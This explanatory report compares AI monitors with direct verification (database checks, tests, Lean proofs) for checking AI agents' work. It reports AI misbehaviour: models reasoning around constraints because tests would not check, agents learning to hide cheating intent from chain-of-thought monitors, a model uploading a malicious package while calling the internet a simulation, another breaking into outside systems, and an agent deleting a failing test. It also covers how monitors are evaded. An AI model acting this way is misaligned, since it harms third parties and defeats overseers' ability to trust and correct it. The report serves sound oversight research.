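Anthropic saw some of this consistency when it replayed part of a real incident with auto mode, the classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. The model involved, Claude Mythos 5, often responded to a block by trying a similar action, which the classifier also blocked. Auto mode limits retries by asking the user what to do after three denials in a row. In the example with independent verdicts, a limit of three tries would reduce the chance of a wrong attempt passing from 67% to 49%.

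### Training against the monitor

If a company trains an agent by rewarding work that the monitor passes, the agent learns over many attempts to do whatever passes. This includes correct work, but also any kind of wrong work that the monitor doesn't recognise.

Suppose an agent makes 500 errors in 10,000 actions, of which 400 are easy and 100 are hard. If training eliminates 95% of the easy errors and none of the hard ones, 20 easy and 100 hard errors remain.

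| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 500 | 120 |
| Errors the monitor catches | 400 | about 28 |
| Errors the monitor misses | 100 | about 92 |
| Recall | 80% | 23% |

The agent now makes only about a quarter as many errors as before, but the number that get past the monitor has barely changed. If the company still believes that the monitor's recall is 80%, it will infer from the 28 confirmed errors that the monitor missed about 7, when it actually missed about 92.

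The monitor is the same in both columns. Its recall fell because the mix of errors changed, so recall measured before training doesn't describe the monitor's performance afterwards. The company would have to measure recall again on the trained agent's errors. It could also keep a second monitor out of training and retries, although training against the first monitor will still have removed some of the errors that the second could catch.

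Selection by a test works the same way. Anthropic used a classifier to look for episodes in Mythos 5's training runs in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. The classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of training episodes, depending on the stage of training. Most commonly, in 42.1% of flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check something. In one case, it acknowledged that restarting a program was technically a violation but did it anyway, partly because the grading covered only the final state of the file.

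This shows that a model can choose to take shortcuts where nobody is checking. It doesn't show that training taught Mythos 5 to do so, because the rate was lower at the middle and end of training than at the start. The classifier can also count only reasoning the model wrote down.

### What reading the agent's reasoning adds

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) examines both the benefit of reading an agent's chain of thought and the effect of training the agent against a monitor that reads it. The researchers looked for cheating on coding tasks by reasoning models such as o3-mini. A monitor that read the chain of thought could be far more effective than one that read only the agent's actions and outputs, even though the monitor, GPT-4o, was less capable than the agent.

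Baker and colleagues then penalised the agent during training when the monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. A small amount of this training made the agent more capable and better behaved. With more of it, the agent learned to keep the intention out of its chain of thought while still cheating at a significant rate, so a fall in the number of flags was no longer evidence of less cheating. Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if this means giving up some improvement in the agent's behaviour.

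The advantage of reading the reasoning may be shrinking. In September 2026, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Astra model is less monitorable than earlier models. OpenAI's language-model reviewer reads the chain of thought, so it may catch less when Astra is the agent than its recall on earlier models suggests.

Even reasoning that an agent writes out in full can mislead a monitor. Anthropic found this when it studied incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

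Anthropic later ran the record through its after-the-fact monitor, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the first-stage reviewer. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, leaving only the user's messages, the tool calls and the tool results, the monitor flagged about 50% of them. The claim that everything was simulated had led the monitor to treat the attack as permitted.

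In this case, the monitor picked up the agent's mistake from the agent's explanation rather than making it independently. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result without the earlier context, they were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. So a reviewer built on the agent's own model can sometimes avoid the agent's mistake if it doesn't read the agent's argument first.

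People can be misled in the same way. In July, Anthropic said that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models wrote. When it edited the record to make the environment look more real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

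In another of the incidents, removing the reasoning would have been a mistake. An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems and eventually wrote in its reasoning about the harm it had caused. Anthropic's monitor flagged that reasoning but none of the user's messages, tool calls or tool results, so it would probably have missed the incident if the model had not done so. Anthropic suggests that the rest of the record may not have contained enough information to show the harm.

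A company could therefore run two reviews, one with the chain of thought and one without, and investigate if either raises a flag. On these two records, each review would have caught the incident that the other was likely to miss. The company would have to handle false alarms from both, and Anthropic doesn't report how many the review without the chain of thought raises on ordinary work.

The flag rates come from Anthropic. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the internal version of that report, so their review is not an independent test of the monitor. Anthropic has separately agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff to investigate the incidents.

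### Agents that choose their errors

If an agent can choose which errors to make, the monitor's average miss rate puts no limit on the share that go undetected. The example monitor catches 80% of errors on average but only 8% of hard ones, so it would catch only 8% of the errors made by an agent that deliberately made only hard ones. At that recall, 10,000 actions without a confirmed error would put an upper bound of about 0.4% on the error rate, ten times the bound at 80% recall. If the agent can find a kind of error that the monitor never catches, there is no bound. More data on past errors doesn't solve this, because those errors came from agents that were not choosing them to avoid the monitor.

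However, current agents often seem bad at evading monitors. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in any of its incidents, including the one where Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a direct test in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors.

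That conclusion depends on the model having to write its plans where a monitor can read them, so it is weaker for a model whose chain of thought is less informative, as Astra's may be. It also dates from June, before Astra's release.

Monitors that read different material are less likely to miss the same mistakes, whether the misses are accidental or deliberate. Anthropic ran two existing monitors on the records of three incidents: the after-the-fact monitor, which reads the chain of thought, and auto mode, which doesn't.

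| Model in the incident | After-the-fact monitor, with chain of thought | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% of actions |
| Internal research model | Would have flagged the incident, but only because the model described the harm | Would have blocked 7% of actions |

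Each monitor does badly on a different incident. Auto mode let most of the internal model's actions through, possibly because they looked like an ordinary security exercise, which auto mode was instructed to allow. Both monitors use Anthropic's models, so the difference seems to come more from their inputs and instructions than from who trained them.

Three incidents are too few to estimate the correlation between the two monitors' misses. Like any replay, the test also leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered. A third set of monitors, the classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks, would have blocked all three incidents near the start of each session, probably because the instructions described an offensive security exercise. They would have stopped a legitimate exercise just as quickly, so Anthropic doesn't use them in these evaluations.

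## What direct verification establishes, and where it fails

An agent and its monitor often make the same mistakes because both interpret what they read in similar ways. Direct verification instead takes its evidence from a database, a running program, the rules of logic or a similar source. A state check covers one outcome, a set of tests covers the cases somebody ran, and a formal proof can cover every case a specification describes.

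### Looking up the result

A state check needs access to whatever the action should have changed, and a value to compare it with. For the $686 refund, a program can search the airline's payment database for a refund of that amount, on that booking, to that card. If it finds none, the agent's announcement was false. Advani's model judges missed most such cases, but a database lookup finds them all unless the query is faulty.

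What else the check can catch depends on where the expected value comes from.

| Source of the expected value | Catches a missing refund | Catches a refund to the wrong passenger | Catches a refund that was not due |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's closing message | Yes | No, if the message repeats the mistake | No |
| The passenger's request | Yes | Yes | No |
| The request, plus a program that applies the fare rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the rules are wrong |

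The check in the first row is the easiest to build, but it only tests whether the agent did what it claims to have done, so an agent that misread the booking number would pass.

Searching the airline's database for a refund won't reveal whether the agent also cancelled the passenger's return flight by mistake. To find unwanted changes, the airline has to compare the whole database before and after the agent acts. This is simple in a benchmark but harder in a live system, where other agents and staff are changing the same data. The check also reveals little about how the agent acted, since an agent that skipped the identity check can still issue the right refund. The result holds only for the moment of the query, so the airline needs a second check later in case the bank has since rejected the payment.

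Running the query takes almost no work. Most of the work is in determining the right answer independently of the agent, which someone has to program for each type of action. This is feasible for refunds, but not for a request like "find me a pleasant hotel", because no database contains the right answer.

Some checks combine monitoring with direct verification. *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes the agency's tools for comparing each citation in an agent's report with a set of documents chosen by people. The tools check whether the source supports the claim, whether the report conveys the source's full message, and whether the source is strong enough for the claim. Because the documents come from outside the agent's record, an invented quotation has no matching text in them. But a language model makes the comparison, so someone still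 has to measure its miss rate.

### Running tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. If the program always behaves the same way under the same conditions, a pass proves that it handles that input correctly but proves nothing about other inputs.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an incorrect AI-written patch to seaborn, a Python charting package, that passed its test. The patch was meant to fix how a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values handles missing data. The test used data in which x and y were both missing, so it didn't catch the patch's errors in other cases. In *Probe to Generate* (2026), an agent changed how the web framework Django formats special characters. Its patch passed every test of the formatting function, but a second function that processes web links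 also needed a change, and no test ran it.

Tests drawn at random from real use can support a claim about untested inputs. If refund software handles 3,000 randomly chosen past requests correctly, its error rate on similar requests is probably below 0.1%, by the rule of three. Hand-picked tests give no such bound, but they can be more useful for finding faults, because a programmer can aim them at rare cases that a random sample would probably miss.

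Running tests is usually cheap. Writing them takes longer, and somebody has to know the right output for each one.

### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks for coding agents. An agent receives a description of a problem in a real software project and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests taken mainly from the human developers' fix. The agent doesn't see these tests.

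In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 such problems, each reviewed by three software engineers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, covering 138 of the problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

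In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a patch that solved the problem under another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. One description listed a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix for three.

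OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model kept failing, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It found flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, and there may be more among the 362 it didn't audit.

OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, while teams of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. Neither group examined the remaining 445 tasks in the same depth, so the true share could be higher. Checking only the actions that a monitor flags can likewise underestimate the share that are incorrect.

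A test that wrongly fails good work wastes a company's time but doesn't let an error through. It can also push an agent towards the wrong goal, because an agent that keeps revising its patch until an over-strict test passes may replace a good solution with one that merely resembles the original developers' code.

### Tests that accept wrong work

The SWE-bench Pro audit also found tests that checked too little. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the investigating agents named it in 4.1%. The filter relied partly on failed attempts, so it may have missed tasks that were too easy to pass.

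*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two other studies that counted the wrong patches directly. In one, 12.75% of 251 patches by an early coding agent were wrong but passed the tests. In the other, which covered three systems on SWE-bench Verified, an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) found more wrong patches by strengthening the tests. Its method first adds tests for code that the patch affects but the existing tests don't run. It then generates plausible wrong patches that the existing tests accept, and writes tests to reject them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches, about 20%. Some of those rejections may be mistaken, since stricter tests can also become too narrow. Before the main experiment, *SWE-ABS* revised or removed new tests in 53 of the 500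 tasks because those tests were tied to details of the developers' own patch.

These percentages show how often passing patches are wrong, which depends partly on how often the agent's patches are wrong overall. Suppose half of an agent's patches pass, and all those that fail are wrong. If 7.8% of the passing patches are also wrong, the tests caught about 93% of the wrong patches. If 20% are wrong, they caught about 83%, only slightly more than the example monitor's 80%. Ordinary test suites are therefore not always much better than a good monitor at catching errors, but programmers can see which cases a test suite leaves out and add them.

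Software maintainers judge a patch by more than whether it passes tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests.

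Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, so not all of the rejected half were incorrect. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. Still, the study shows that the tests left out much of what maintainers want from a patch.

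METR's maintainers also reviewed AI patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of those problems. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's 59.4%, because the two audits counted different things. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing, and counted those whose tests could reject a correct solution. METR counted patches that the tests had wrongly rejected, which excludes bad patches that failed flawed tests.

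### How a proof checker works

Testing checks specific scenarios, while formal verification gives certainty about every case within a given model (*Towards Responsible AI*, 2025). A proof can therefore cover infinitely many inputs.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even, one can argue as follows:

1. A number is even if it is twice some whole number.
2. So the two even numbers can be written as 2m and 2n.
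3. Their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n).
4. m + n is a whole number, so the sum is even.

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write proofs in full detail. A comparatively small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. If a language model wrote 2(m × n) in step 3, the kernel would reject the proof because that step doesn't follow by any of the rules.

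The kernel can check a proof without relying on whatever produced it. A model can guess, make thousands of failed attempts or be unable to explain why its argument works, and none of this affects whether the final proof is valid. Retrying against a sound proof checker gives the model more chances to find a valid proof without letting invalid ones through, whereas retrying against the example monitor tripled the share of approved results that were wrong.

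Readers still have to trust a few things: the kernel, the computer it runs on, the axioms (statements assumed without proof) and the theorem's wording. Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, and an independently written kernel can check the proof again. Lean also lets an author leave a step unproved for the time being by writing the keyword "sorry". noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a set of results that OpenAI published in August 2026, all with Lean proofs. According to Quartz (2026), none of these proofs contains "sorry".

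Experts used to need a very long time to write proofs in formal language, but AI is making this faster. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for fluid flow. Putting the solution into formal language and verifying it took another 17 hours.

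### A valid proof of the wrong statement

An airline could prove that its refund software never pays out more than the fare, but software that never pays anything also has this property. If the airline's policy mistakenly says "full fare", as in the earlier example, a proof that the software follows the policy guarantees that it will overpay every time.

A statement can also be true because it never applies. "Every refund above $500 has an approval" is easy to prove about a formal model in which refunds above $500 can't occur. If they can occur in the real system, the proof doesn't show that they have approvals. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a similar gap in its own method, where the verifier accepts the proof and every automatic check passes, yet nothing monitors the running system's safety-relevant behaviour. It proposes checking that each safety condition applies to at least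 one situation that can arise.

Language models now often translate ordinary language into formal statements. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that these translations usually follow the rules of the formal language but often get the meaning wrong. A proof based on a mistranslation can give false assurance.

Even when the theorem is right, the formal proof may not match the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original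 argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution too. In one lemma (an intermediate result), the paper's claimed bound on a function requires control of four extra derivatives (rates of change). The closest Lean version requires five, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's text, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

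This matters little to people who only want to know whether the theorem is true, as long as its formal statement is right, but it matters more to those who want to reuse the paper's lemmas. Similarly, if an agent writes a program, proves it correct and explains how it works, the proof covers the program, but the explanation could still be wrong.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says "many of the proofs" have Lean versions. These Lean versions cover about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The other results relied on more ordinary checking, and OpenAI warned that some of them might contain errors.

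A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while the later Infobae article credits outside experts.

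Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. Human readers can find such errors too, but reading 722 manuscripts is a lot of work. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

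Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. When only a reader or a model judges the solutions, such a large number of attempts makes it more likely that convincing mistakes will be accepted. The number of failed attempts doesn't matter for the results with Lean proofs.

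Outsiders also need access to a proof to check it. Hindustan Times reports that on 26 October OpenAI announced a result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examined it. Until OpenAI releases the proof, outsiders can rely only on the company's claim and, eventually, the committee's judgment.

### When a model reports the verified result

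A language model can misreport a correct result when passing it on to the user. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested this with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. A separate check confirmed each of the solver's answers. Five small open models then received each confirmed answer and had to report it.

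When the material contained nothing misleading, four of the five models always reported the answer correctly, and the fifth got it wrong four times. When it also contained misleading text, the models reported the opposite of the confirmed answer in 61% of 480 trials. In 57% of those failures, the model repeated the solver's answer correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. A monitor that only checked whether the model had quoted the solver correctly would have missed these cases.

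Warning the models about untrusted text reduced the failures to 14%. Huang and Deng's more reliable solution is to have ordinary software turn the solver's answer into the final message, without a language model. An airline could likewise show passengers the refund status directly from its database and leave the agent to explain what happens next. Bypassing the model works only when the answer follows mechanically from the verified result. The study tested models with 8 to 20 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions, so its failure rates may not apply to the strongest models.

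### The debate over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want proofs to provide much broader assurance about AI. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI. In it, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or other auditable evidence that the system stays within the specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares the aim of such quantitative guarantees to safety standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors. It also says current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

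Critics doubt that anyone can write the first two parts for real-world tasks. A world model for the airline would have to include banks, passengers, staff and anything else that might affect a payment. *Towards Responsible AI* favours formal methods but warns that their guarantees are only as good as the model. The specification is at least as hard to write. A person understands "Don't mislead the passenger", but nobody has a formula that distinguishes a misleading sentence from a tactful one.

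*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) also raises a theoretical objection. It argues that every sound formal system has limits on what it can verify, because some cases contain more information than the system can describe, and that more computing power wouldn't remove these limits. For agents, this seems less serious than the problem of specification, because a company can forbid any action its verifier can't prove acceptable. That rule would block some good actions, but the allowed ones would still have valid proofs.

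*Containment Verification*, a later response, proves only properties of the software around an AI model, so the guarantee holds whatever the model outputs. An airline could use this approach to prove that no refund above $500 goes out without an approval, even if the agent is incompetent or malicious. The method covers only rules about actions, their inputs and the state of the system, which excludes truthfulness and manipulation because they depend on what the model's words mean. The proof also applies to a formal description of the software, which might differ from the Python code that runs.

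Preventing bad actions also doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights a study of customer-service agents in which blocking most unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safe, completed tasks. For example, an agent that never issues an unapproved refund may still fail to issue a refund that a passenger is owed.

The advocates have a good case where people can state the rule exactly and software controls every way of breaking it. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more rules of that kind will be worth proving. But a proof can't determine what the airline's refund policy should be. The critics' objection still holds for the broader claim that an agent did its work correctly.

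### How verification fails differently from monitoring

Direct verification can also be wrong, but people can usually list what it depends on. A state check depends on the query, the expected value and the time of the lookup. A test depends on its inputs, expected outputs and software environment. A proof depends on its statement, its axioms, its checker and how well it matches the real system. A programmer can read the seaborn test, notice that x and y are always missing together, and add the other cases. Reading a monitor's instructions doesn't show in the same way which errors it will miss.

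People can inspect an assumption and still miss what is wrong with it. Three engineers had reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI's audit found the remaining flaws. But once someone identifies such a flaw, they can say exactly which earlier results it affects and rerun those checks.

The agent's explanation also doesn't affect the result of a direct check. Anthropic's monitor missed most of Mythos 5's attack because the model had called it a simulation, whereas a database lookup returns the same rows whatever the agent writes about them. A bad explanation doesn't make a valid proof fail, either. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the Navier–Stokes proof was correct, although they had so far learned very little from its 166 pages.

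This protection depends on keeping the check out of the agent's control. An agent that can edit the payment database, choose the theorem or delete a failing test can pass the check with incorrect work, without having to persuade anyone. In Zhang's study, a coding agent removed a test it couldn't convert, so the remaining tests couldn't catch an error in what that test had covered.

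## How monitoring and verification are combined into a claim of correctness

A monitor can read every action cheaply, but it misses many errors. A direct check is more reliable, but somebody has to work out the right answer first. A company that has both can use the monitor to choose which actions to check directly.

### Sorting actions before checking them

In this arrangement, people or programs verify every action the monitor flags. They also verify a random sample of the actions it passes, to measure how much it misses. They directly check actions that would be very expensive or impossible to undo, whether or not the monitor flags them.

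In one version of the running example, 1,000 of the 10,000 actions are refunds, 23% of them wrong, and 9,000 are lookups, 3% of them wrong. If the company verifies all the refunds, the 650 or so lookups that the monitor flags, and 5% of the lookups that it passes, it makes about 2,070 checks. If the checks are always right, they find all 230 wrong refunds and about 219 of the 270 wrong lookups. About 51 of the 500 errors remain, all of them in lookups. The same number of checks spread at random over the 10,000 actions would find about 104 errors and leave 396.

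The random sample uses about 417 of those checks and finds only 2 or 3 errors, but without it the company could not tell whether 51 errors remain or 500.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes sorting on a far larger scale. Anthropic used an agent to search for transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It scanned about 141,000 of these transcripts and found three incidents. The agent had missed a set of relevant transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. That set included a fourth incident, from January 2026.

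It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The scan found all four known incidents, which shows with 95% confidence only that it catches more than about 47% of such incidents. That lower bound also assumes that undiscovered incidents are as easy to find as the known ones. Carefully checking a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside would give better evidence about what that stage missed, though incidents this rare would probably not turn up in a sample of any practical size.

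### When a check is worth its cost

Let *q* be the chance that an action is wrong after the monitor's verdict, *H* the harm if it is wrong and nobody checks, and *C* the cost of a check. Without a check, the company loses *q* × *H* on average. With a check that always finds the error in time, it pays *C* and loses nothing more. So it should verify the action when

*q* × *H* > *C*

If the check finds only some errors, the left side is multiplied by the share it finds.

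Suppose a check takes a person ten minutes and costs $5. A wrong refund costs the airline $686, and a wrong lookup costs $20 to fix.

| Action and verdict | Chance of error | Average loss if unchecked | Worth a $5 check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, flagged | 83% | $567 | Yes |
| Refund, clean verdict | 5.9% | $41 | Yes |
| Lookup, flagged | 33% | $6.60 | Yes |
| Lookup, clean verdict | 0.65% | $0.13 | No |

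The airline should check the $686 refund whatever the monitor's verdict. The verdict changes the decision only for refunds between about $6 and $85. A check costs $5 of somebody's time, which isn't worth spending on a refund below $6 even if the monitor flags it. Above $85, a check is worthwhile even without a flag. If it had no monitor, the airline would check every refund above about $22. With the monitor, it can skip unflagged refunds between $22 and $85, but it should also check flagged ones between $6 and $22.

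A database query that costs a cent would be worth running on every action in the table, including the clean lookups. Where a check that cheap exists, the company has little need for a monitor to check the same thing. It can reserve the monitor for what a query can't check, such as whether the agent misled the passenger.

The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of *q*. The audit of 456 clean verdicts put the example monitor's recall between 63% and 93%. The refund size above which a clean verdict still needs a check is $48 at the lowest recall and $232 at the highest. A cautious airline would use $48. If it had reason to think that the agent could choose errors the monitor misses, it should not count clean verdicts as evidence and should go back to $22.

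*H* should count only the harm that an early check prevents. If the airline's monthly comparison with the bank would recover most mistaken refunds anyway, checking them today is worth less than the table implies.

When an action is irreversible, the full harm counts in deciding whether to check it. Suppose an airline's agent can delete a production database, a mistaken deletion costs $10 million, and 0.1% of its deletions are mistakes. If a check costs $5, the airline could skip it only when the chance of error is below 1 in 2 million. The monitor would need a recall of about 99.95%. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would require it to catch about 6,300 known errors without missing one, so it is much easier to check every deletion.

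The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $10 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $100,000. If losing $10 million would bankrupt a company, it should check more than the rule suggests.

### Estimating an error rate from many verdicts and few checks

A company may also want to know how often its agent is wrong overall. It could verify 500 random actions and ignore the monitor. In the running example it would expect to find 25 errors, which gives an estimate of 5%, plus or minus about 1.9 percentage points.

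Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) showed in *Prediction-powered inference* how to improve such an estimate with cheap predictions for the cases that nobody checked. One of their examples combines satellite-based predictions of deforestation in the Amazon with a small number of human labels. With monitor verdicts as the predictions, the estimate is

error rate ≈ share wrong in the sample + λ × (share flagged outside the sample − share flagged in the sample)

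The original method sets λ to 1. In a follow-up, *PPI++* (2023), Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic choose λ from the data.

Suppose the 500 checked actions include 28 errors (5.6%), and the monitor flagged 50 of the 500 (10%) but only 8.7% of the other 9,500. Because the monitor flagged a higher share of the sample, the sample probably has a higher share of errors too, and the estimate should be lowered. With λ = 0.42, it falls from 5.6% to about 5.0%, the true rate. With λ = 1, it falls to 4.3%, which is too low.

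The best λ depends on how closely flags and errors go together. Let *Y* be 1 if an action is wrong and 0 otherwise, and *F* be 1 if the monitor flags it. With *n* checked actions and *N* others, the variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would scatter from one random sample to another, is

[Var(*Y*) − 2λ Cov(*Y*, *F*) + λ² Var(*F*)(1 + *n*/*N*)] / *n*

The running example supplies the numbers:

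- Var(*Y*) = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475
- Var(*F*) = 0.0875 × 0.9125 = 0.0798
- Cov(*Y*, *F*) = 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.0875 = 0.0356
- *n* = 500 and *N* = 9,500

If the company ignores the monitor, λ is 0 and the bracket is 0.0475. The bracket is smallest, at 0.0324, when λ = Cov(*Y*, *F*) / [Var(*F*)(1 + *n*/*N*)], or about 0.42. Using the monitor's verdicts on the other 9,500 actions therefore reduces the variance by 32%, as much as about 233 extra checks would (733 in total).

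With λ = 1 the bracket is 0.0603, which is 27% more variance than the company would get by ignoring the monitor. This untuned method in effect measures how often the monitor is wrong and corrects the flag count accordingly. In this example the monitor misjudges 5.75% of actions, while the agent gets only 5% wrong, so the company is estimating the rate of a slightly more common event, which is harder to do precisely.

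The monitor can help more if the company uses its verdicts to choose which actions to verify. For example, the company could check 160 random flagged actions and 340 random unflagged ones, work out the error rate in each group, and weight each rate by the group's share of all actions to estimate the overall error rate.

| How the company uses 500 checks | 95% margin of error | Equivalent number of random checks without a monitor |
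|---|---|---|
| Random checks, monitor ignored | ±1.9 points | 500 |
| Random checks, λ = 1 | ±2.2 points | 394 |
| Random checks, λ = 0.42 | ±1.6 points | 733 |
| Checks chosen by verdict | ±1.2 points | about 1,190 |

Unlike the correction that Lee and colleagues use, these methods don't require the company to know its monitor's recall. A wrong recall figure makes that correction's result wrong, whereas a bad monitor only makes these methods' estimates less precise. If the monitor's flags were unrelated to errors, a tuned λ would be close to zero. The methods do require that the checks be correct and that the checked actions be a random sample, either of all actions or of each group. Checks that only reread the record would make the estimate too low, however narrow its margin of error.

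The monitor's verdicts help much less when errors are rare. If 0.1% of actions are wrong, the tuned method reduces the variance by about 1%, which is what about 6 extra checks would achieve. At that error rate, nearly all the monitor's flags are false alarms, and a random sample of 500 actions will usually contain no errors.

### How aviation decides when a tool can replace a check

Aircraft software engineers have used automated checks for decades, and they have rules for when such a check counts as evidence. DO-178C, the standard that aviation regulators accept for airliner software, requires developers to qualify a tool if it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies the tool's output. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify the tool.

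By this rule, a monitor's flags need no qualification as long as people check each one, but its clean verdicts need qualification if the company relies on them instead of having people read the records.

The amount of work depends on what could go wrong. The strictest requirements apply to tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, because they could put an error into it. The requirements are lighter for a tool that could only fail to detect an error, but for more critical software they become stricter if the developers also use the tool's result to justify skipping another step. If an airline let a monitor replace human reading of the agent's records, the lighter requirements would apply. If the airline then stopped comparing its books with the bank's because the monitor had flagged so little, it would be using the monitor to justify dropping a different check, and under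 the aviation rules it would have to meet stricter requirements.

Even the lightest level of qualification requires the developers to write down what the tool is supposed to do and show that it does so in the environment where they will use it. A requirement such as "Flag every refund that differs from the fare rules by more than $1" is testable, but "Flag whatever looks wrong" would be hard to qualify because nobody could say which test results would count as a failure. Qualification also applies to a particular use of a particular version. For a monitor, a new model or new instructions would count as a new version, and a change to the agent might count as a new use.

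### How auditors rank evidence

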